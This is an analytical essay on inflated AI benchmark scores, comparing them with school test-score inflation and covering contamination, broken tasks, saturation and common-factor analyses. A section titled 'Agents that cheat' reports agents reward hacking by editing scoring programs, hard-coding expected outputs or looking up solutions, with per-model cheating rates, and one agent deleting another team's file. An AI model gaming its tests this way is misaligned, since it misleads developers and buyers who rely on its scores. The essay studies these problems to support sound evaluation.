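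These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores. Remembering a popular project's code doesn't always inflate a score, since a programmer who knows the history of Django, a widely used web framework, is better at fixing it. But a score that depends on this memory misleads a buyer who wants to know how the model will handle the company's private code.

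The faults also push scores in different directions. Overly strict tests make a capable model look worse, unless it has memorized what they require. Weak tests make models look better. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated stricter tests and found that about one in five "solved" SWE-bench tasks had a wrong solution. So a rise from 75 to 81 percent could mean better programming, more memorization or more wrong solutions that the tests miss. OpenAI says that improvements no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software development, a stronger claim that its evidence makes plausible but doesn't prove.

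OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that, at release, the same four models led the new benchmark as led SWE-bench Verified, but with much lower scores. This resembles the ImageNet result. But the new tasks were harder by design, so we can't use the lower scores to measure how inflated the old ones were.

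The recommendation lasted five months. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent are broken. An automated review with human checks put the figure at 27 percent, and a panel of engineers put it at 34. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test required two. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

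If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70 percent from those alone. To reach 80.3 percent, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could account for some of these passes, since the engineers found them in 9 percent of all tasks. Lucky guesses and memory are the most likely explanations for the rest. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their own SWE-bench Pro scores despite adding footnotes about possible memorisation.

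OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement. Some evaluators have moved to DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from the startup Datacurve. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that models with similar scores on SWE-bench Pro were much further apart on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led with 70 percent, 16 points ahead of the next model. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of more than 4 points, so a lead of 16 points is probably real but a lead of 5 may not be. Faulty tests can also spread scores out, so a wider spread doesn't show that a benchmark is valid.

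### Testing with damaged questions

Song, Yan and colleagues make the comparison with schools explicit in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (March 2026). They argue that benchmarks have become like a bureaucracy's entrance exams, which decide who is selected and therefore what everyone studies for. They distinguish "exam-oriented competence", the ability to give right answers in a fixed format, from understanding that carries over to new tasks. They accept that exam-oriented competence is useful, since companies often use models with standard prompts and fixed formats, but they object to treating it as proof of such understanding.

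They also propose a way to detect contamination without writing new questions. One copy of a model passes a question to a second copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the control condition, the first copy passes on the question as fully as it can. In the other conditions, one to nine copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material. The answering copy works from their combined results.

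Damaging a question shouldn't make it easier. If a model does better with damaged versions, Song and colleagues suspect that scattered fragments of the question have triggered its memory of the benchmark. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Five models beat their own control score with one damaged version, and ten did with eight.

Song and colleagues count any improvement as an anomaly, even a single extra right answer, and with only 100 questions, chance alone would produce many of those. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its control score in all nine conditions, but every condition used the same control score, so one unlucky control run could make all nine look like improvements. Its biggest gain was 7 points, from 12 questions it newly got right and 5 it newly got wrong. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time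 in seven.

Some gains are too large to be luck, such as Qwen3.5-35B's rise from 16 to 42 percent. But this model also scored zero in three conditions, and a related one scored zero in five. Someone who guesses on 100 multiple-choice questions will get some right, so a score of zero suggests a technical fault, such as answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The same fault might have lowered the control score of 16, in which case the gain would have nothing to do with memory.

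More versions may also help for an innocent reason. If each damaged version has a 70 percent chance of keeping a particular fact, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of three versions keeps it, so combining them restores most of what each one lost. That alone would only bring the model back to its control score. But several rewordings may also make a confusing question clearer, and the copies that write them may solve part of the problem. Song and colleagues allow for a benefit from combining versions but assume that it is small.

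Running the same procedure on questions written last week could test this assumption. If damaged versions help there too, memory of the benchmark can't be the reason. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that any of the 12 models' scores are contaminated.

### Does hiding the questions help?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so similarly that their scores no longer show which is better. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on hidden test data alone.

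This is weak evidence against hiding the questions, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so if hiding made no difference, there would still be a 7 percent chance that none of the four was saturated. The best possible result for private tests would therefore not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The measure of saturation is also less straightforward than the headline figure suggests. Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and divide it by an estimate of the random error in that gap:

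$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and they class a benchmark as highly saturated when $S$ is at least 0.7. They calculate the error as if a benchmark with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

This choice makes a big difference. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 88. If the formula treats the benchmark as having 100 questions, the error is 4.4 points and $S$ is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. If it uses all 10,000, the error is 0.44 points and $S$ is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated $S$ with the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed much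 less. The finding that "nearly half" are saturated therefore depends heavily on the formula. The formula also helps explain why larger benchmarks seemed less saturated, since more questions always mean a smaller estimated error.

Saturation is different from score inflation. If every pupil in a class learns to multiply, a multiplication test will stop separating them, even if the school keeps the questions secret. Hiding questions is meant to stop models from memorising the answers. The controlled experiments give good reason to think it helps with this, but a developer who knows the topics and format of a private test can still produce thousands of similar questions.

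A private test can still be exposed, because an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers if the model runs only there. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on GSM1k problems received this way, but held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked.

A more serious problem is that secrecy hides mistakes. Outsiders could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because they could read them. If a company's internal benchmark has just as many, its customers won't know. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1 percent on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5 for the previous model, but did not disclose how it had chosen or checked the tasks. He wants developers to publish an "audit trail" with every score, including what reviewers found and what the developer did to prevent leaks.

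Haimes and colleagues suggest publishing half of a benchmark's questions and keeping the other half private, which can provide some of the benefits of both approaches. Anyone can check the public half for faults, and the private half probably has similar ones. Comparing scores on the two halves can also reveal leaked answers, but it can't reveal coaching.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can raise its score without solving the task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. It might change that program, or write code that produces the expected output only in the cases the program checks. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. An agent with internet access may also look up a published solution, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls "solution contamination". Unlike ordinary contamination, this happens during the test, so clean training data won't prevent it.

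Gray Swan, a security company, began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

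The differences between the extremes are far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

These rates aren't directly comparable to Jacob and Levitt's estimate of cheating by teachers in Chicago. Jacob and Levitt counted classrooms under normal conditions, while Gray Swan chose scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is closer to carelessness with other people's property than to changing answers on an exam. A rate of 8 percent therefore doesn't mean that 8 percent of a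 model's passes on a programming benchmark are false.

Cheating has a similar effect on scores in both settings, but in Chicago the teachers cheated, and their pupils may not have known. An AI agent cheats on its own test, possibly against its developer's wishes.

Cheating by agents should be easier to investigate than cheating in schools. Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from strange patterns of answers, whereas evaluators can record every command an agent runs. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has a language model read these records and flag any action that breaks the stated rules. The model misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Evaluators can remove any false passes they find from the score, but they can't remove the effect of coaching.

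### Work without an answer key

The most direct way to test whether a high programming score matters in practice is to give people the model and see whether they get more done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 experienced programmers list 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

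These tools are now well out of date. In early 2026 METR, the research group that ran the trial, reported on a second trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

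The first result doesn't prove that benchmark scores were inflated. A SWE-bench task is finished when the code passes the tests, but a programmer on a real project also has to satisfy reviewers, write documentation and keep the code easy to change. The programmers in the trial also spent time writing instructions and checking the results. A model's score on self-contained bug fixes could be accurate even if the model slows down an expert. But a buyer who took the score as a measure of time saved would have been badly misled, and the programmers were badly wrong about the time saved even though they had used the tools themselves.

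Unsolved mathematical problems offer a cleaner check on memorisation, because they have no known answers to leak. AI models solved several such problems in 2026. The models may have trained on thousands of other proofs, and that practice may have helped, but if so, it carried over to problems that nobody had solved before.

Such results are less useful for judging how inflated a benchmark score is. Open problems aren't a random sample from a defined domain, and some are much easier than others, so the number a model has solved isn't comparable to a school test score. A model could also solve a few of them even if its 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro is inflated.

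## Where pupils and models differ

In schools and in AI, scores have risen without an equal gain on a second test, and narrow practice explains at least part of the gap. But a finding about pupils applies to models only if it doesn't depend on something specific to children. Models learn differently from pupils, their scores may mean something different, and outsiders have different ways of checking them.

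### A timetable and a computing budget

When a school adds an hour of drill, it has to take the hour from something else. An AI developer can add benchmark-like data without removing any other data. Adding 100 billion tokens of it to a planned pretraining run of 10 trillion, for example, makes the run 1 percent longer. Reallocation would then be a serious problem for schools but a minor one for AI.

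Developers do have limits, though. With a fixed computing budget, the extra tokens replace others. A model also has a fixed number of parameters, and training that improves one skill can damage another. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a study that fine-tuned several models on the training questions of reading and question-answering benchmarks. The models' performance doubled, but training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

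Staff time may be the tightest limit. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks with a way to score the model's attempts, and people have to choose and build them. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he had heard all the companies have teams producing environments. He thinks those teams take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the evaluations they want the next release to look good on. An engineer who spends a month on competition problems has a month less for messy real codebases, however much computing power the company has.

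Having room for everything also doesn't prevent score inflation. In the earlier example, inflation was the same whether or not general teaching and drill competed for time. A developer with plenty of computing power could therefore release a model that is better than the last one at everything but still has inflated scores.

### Verbatim memory

A pupil can memorise the answers to 40 questions, but hardly to the 14,042 in MMLU. Large models can retain far more than a pupil can. Fodor describes a study in which GPT-4 had learned five of seven public datasets well enough to generate accurate samples from them. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major model they had tested had detailed knowledge of the contents of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning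 competitions.

This makes some remedies from schools less suitable for AI. Hanushek's idea of publishing a huge question bank in advance depends partly on pupils having poor memories. If the bank contains 10,000 long-division problems, a child will find it easier to learn long division than to memorise 10,000 answers. A model might learn the method or memorise the answers, so evaluators would need to keep changing the numbers. SciEval, a science benchmark, generates some of its questions afresh. GPT-4 scored 65 percent on the benchmark's fixed, public physics questions and 26 percent on the generated ones. Fodor blames contamination for the drop, though the generated questions may also have been harder.

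The difference in memory between pupils and models matters less than it seems, because much of the score inflation in schools didn't depend on remembering questions. Pupils in the 1991 district study did about as well when the questions were new but the format was familiar. Memorisation is also easier to detect than coaching, since new questions in the same format are enough to reveal it.

### No model without its training data

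To call a score inflated, we need some idea of what the test-taker would have scored without special preparation. We can easily imagine this for a pupil, who could read and count before she saw a past paper. A model before training is a set of random numbers that produces gibberish. All its abilities come from training, so it is hard to separate the data that taught it general skills from the data that only prepared it for the test.

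Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, raised a related problem in language research, where benchmarks usually came with their own training examples and so were both the teaching material and the test. An intelligence test, by contrast, gives a standard set of tasks to someone who can already function without it. In a footnote, he compared training on a benchmark's own examples to a school preparing its pupils specifically for a test, which people would normally think undermines the test. He concluded that a benchmark score couldn't establish whether a system had an ability, only how well a learning method could pick up that ability from a particular dataset.

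That was reasonable to measure when everyone trained on the same examples. Developers now choose their own training data, so a score reflects both the learning method and an unknown amount of practice. But a pretrained model can already do a lot before anyone fine-tunes it for a benchmark, which makes it more like the person taking an intelligence test.

Thankaraj and colleagues measured score inflation by comparing models trained with and without benchmark-shaped data, so a baseline also doesn't have to be an untouched state. School researchers rarely have an untouched state either. The pupils in the 1991 study, for example, had spent years in schools that cared about test scores. The main obstacle for AI is practical, because a developer willing to pay for the run can train a second model without the suspicious data, but outsiders usually can't.

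### Two students of competitive programming

Sutskever compared models to two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations. He was trying to explain why models that do well on hard evaluations can still respond to a bug report by introducing a second bug, then bring back the first when told about the second.

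Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever replied that such students have the "it" factor. But if the second student is more talented, she would probably have had the better career even if the other student had never practised, so we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of practice. The example is a good reason to treat a score as weaker evidence of talent when it follows heavy practice, but it is not a reason to think that training on fewer competition problems would make a model better at other programming.

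Patel also suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice, and asked whether it might resemble childhood or evolution. Sutskever saw some similarities but doubted that pretraining has a real human counterpart. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that AI models make. If he is right, it is hard to tell from a model's hours of practice which of the two students it resembles.

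Success in programming contests once seemed to be a sign of a worse employee. In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a statistical model to predict how well the company's employees performed, and contest success lowered an employee's predicted performance. Peter Norvig of Google later suggested that winners were used to producing a quick solution and moving on.

Selection could produce the same result, as *Berkson's paradox* (2015) explains. Suppose a master's programme scores applicants from 0 to 100 on both contests and job performance, and admits those with a total of at least 150. An applicant with 60 for contests needs at least 90 for job performance, while one with 100 needs only 50. If the two scores are unrelated among applicants and spread evenly over the range, their correlation among those admitted is −0.5, even though contests didn't lower anyone's job performance. *No, programming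 competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) also objects to drawing conclusions from Google's model, which covered only people the company had hired. Norvig eventually withdrew the finding because the correlation disappeared when Google collected more data.

### What a high score implies

If a woman plays chess very well, we can infer that she is good at learning other things too. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have used more general abilities to learn it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this inference doesn't work for machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it was useless for anything except chess and similar games.

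His explanation is that developers can raise a system's skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He gives the example of a lookup table that stores each practice situation with the right action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, this table could master any video game, because it would always have a close match. More data would make it better at that game but no better at handling anything unfamiliar.

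OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, far more practice than any pupil could get. It beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Testing a system on many games instead of one doesn't solve the problem if the developer knows the games in advance. A programmer can study one type of IQ puzzle and write a program that solves new puzzles of that type, but the programmer has done the thinking. Chollet therefore wants evaluators to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developer, and to account for the knowledge and practice that went into a score. He regards intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply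 in the form of a dialogue, doubts that this covers everything people mean by intelligence but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of it, which is enough to support Chollet's criticism of test scores.

His description of the technology has held up less well. In 2019 he thought deep-learning systems were conceptually similar to the lookup table, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better. AI models have since solved open mathematical problems, which had no known solutions to look up. But he is still right that a high score on familiar tasks could come from either broad ability or extensive practice.

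Fodor makes a similar argument from IQ tests, where coaching makes a score worse at predicting how someone will do on other tasks. He expects the problem to be worse for language models, because developers can adapt the model's design, its settings and all its training data to a test, while a tutor can only add some lessons to a child's existing education. This shows that developers have more ways to inflate a score, but experiments and audits are needed to measure how much inflation they actually cause.

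A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model, even if the model hasn't practised for it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that such tests rely on assumptions about how people think. For example, psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children understand other minds. A child might have to predict where a girl will look for a toy that someone moved while she was away. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories like this, but another researcher found that small changes to the stories made models do much worse. Models may have read thousands of similar stories in training, a problem the test's designers had little reason to expect with children.

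Millière and Buckner add that failures can also mislead us. When people lose track of a long sentence, we don't conclude that they can't speak their own language, and a model's mistakes may likewise come from something other than a missing ability.

### Do model scores share a common factor?

A human test score is more informative because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers often measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, that sum typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation in a set of cognitive tests. If model scores had less in common than this, one benchmark would be a poor guide to the others.

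AI benchmarks seem to have at least as much in common as school tests do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component captured 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It would have captured about 20 percent if the benchmarks were unrelated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and found a lower figure, about 50 percent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

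But a common factor can have an uninteresting cause. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, the three results would be strongly correlated, because older children do better at all of them. Release date and size could play the same role for models. When Krakauer removed the general upward trend over time, the common component still captured 77 percent.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method did. The dominant factor may still reflect a real difference in ability, because larger language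 models may be better at most things, just as a 15-year-old is more capable than a 5-year-old.

Krakauer also claims that the factor has weakened since developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges.

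He also sees signs of specialisation in what remains after he removes the common component from the five benchmarks. Of the ten remaining correlations, seven are negative, and the average is −0.24. But simple arithmetic predicts almost exactly this average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so once it is gone, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. If the remaining scores on each benchmark vary by the same amount, the average correlation between $K$ benchmarks is

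$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five. The pattern of individual correlations is better evidence of specialisation. Scores on MATH and GPQA, which both contain very hard problems, still rose and fell together. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor with some links left over between particular benchmarks.

We can't infer from a common factor whether practice on one benchmark will help with others. Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller. Similarly, models that score high on coding may also score high on science, but that doesn't mean training on coding questions will improve a model's science. The controlled training experiments are much better evidence on this point.

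### Preparing for everything

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on them simultaneously. Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores.

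A weaker second component gave Epoch AI a small reason to favour the contingent explanation. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this focus apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

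If the contingent explanation is right, developers can still follow the strategy that Spiesberger and colleagues described and train a model on every common task, whereas no school could rehearse everything its pupils will meet as adults. Patel suggested a version of this strategy to Sutskever, saying that if competition problems don't teach a model good judgement about real code, developers should add environments that do. If the practice material covered the whole domain, a high score would no longer be inflated.

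This is realistic for some domains and not for others. Suppose office work draws on 200 skills and every task combines three of them. Training a model on 100,000 of the 1,313,400 possible combinations would cover less than 8 percent of them. A model that can combine skills it learned separately doesn't need to practise every combination, but it then relies on transfer rather than coverage. The drop on Factory-GSM, where only the settings of the problems changed, is a reason not to assume that even easy transfer will work.

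Epoch AI doubts there is any limit in principle to covering more tasks. But in the contingent world, developers would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and progress would depend on investors continuing to fund the work.

### When the tested task is the real task

A school wants a pupil to be able to use arithmetic later, and nobody needs her exam answers for their own sake. A company that buys an AI model, though, may want it to do exactly the task in the test, in which case training for the test also trains the model for the job. Schlangen distinguishes "product tasks", such as translation, which are useful in themselves, from benchmark tasks, which are useful only for what they reveal about an ability. Chollet accepts that a score on a task is a perfectly good measure if that task is the whole goal.

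However, this difference depends more on the test than on whether a pupil or a model takes it. A driving test covers much of what drivers do, and few people object when instructors teach to it. No customer needs the answers to GSM8K, and programmers have already made the changes that the tasks in SWE-bench come from. Companies advertise scores on these benchmarks because buyers treat the scores as evidence about other work.

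Schools and AI developers train for different purposes, which affects who gets hurt. When a school spends a year on drill, its pupils lose a year of better lessons. In Texas, weak pupils at schools close to a "Recognized" rating were still earning less at 25. A developer who regrets a narrow round of training can go back to an earlier copy of the model, and the people harmed are mostly buyers who trusted the score. The case against drilling pupils can therefore be strong even when their scores are accurate, while the case against drilling models depends mainly on people drawing the wrong conclusions from the scores.

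### Copies that can sit the test again

Testing can change pupils, who remember questions, get tired and may stop trying. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers questions. An auditor can therefore give one copy the original question and another a reworded version, and repeat this thousands of times without either copy practising on the other's question.

The developer can still learn from the test if the questions reach its computers and it trains its next model on them. Sculley and colleagues therefore want evaluators to treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model. This rule is stricter than necessary if the developer discards the questions, but outsiders can't easily check that. Sculley and colleagues would also replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks from AI competitions, even if this made results harder to reproduce.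 They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they have an interest in this solution.

Secrecy about training is a more serious obstacle. Researchers can interview teachers about how they prepare pupils, as they did in Kentucky, but developers rarely let outsiders look through their training data. Epoch AI suggests testing the deep and contingent explanations with an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. If scores on it still followed the common factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But nobody outside the companies knows which tasks would be unusual for their models.

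Copying models could at least solve Neal's problem of comparing one year with another without repeating questions. A school can't give the 2012 test to fifth-graders as they were in 2011, but an auditor can write new questions and give them to both last year's model and this year's, as long as the questions don't depend on recent events the older model couldn't know about. This works only if the older model is still available, and developers often withdraw old models, as happened to the version of GPT-3 that part of TruthfulQA relied on.
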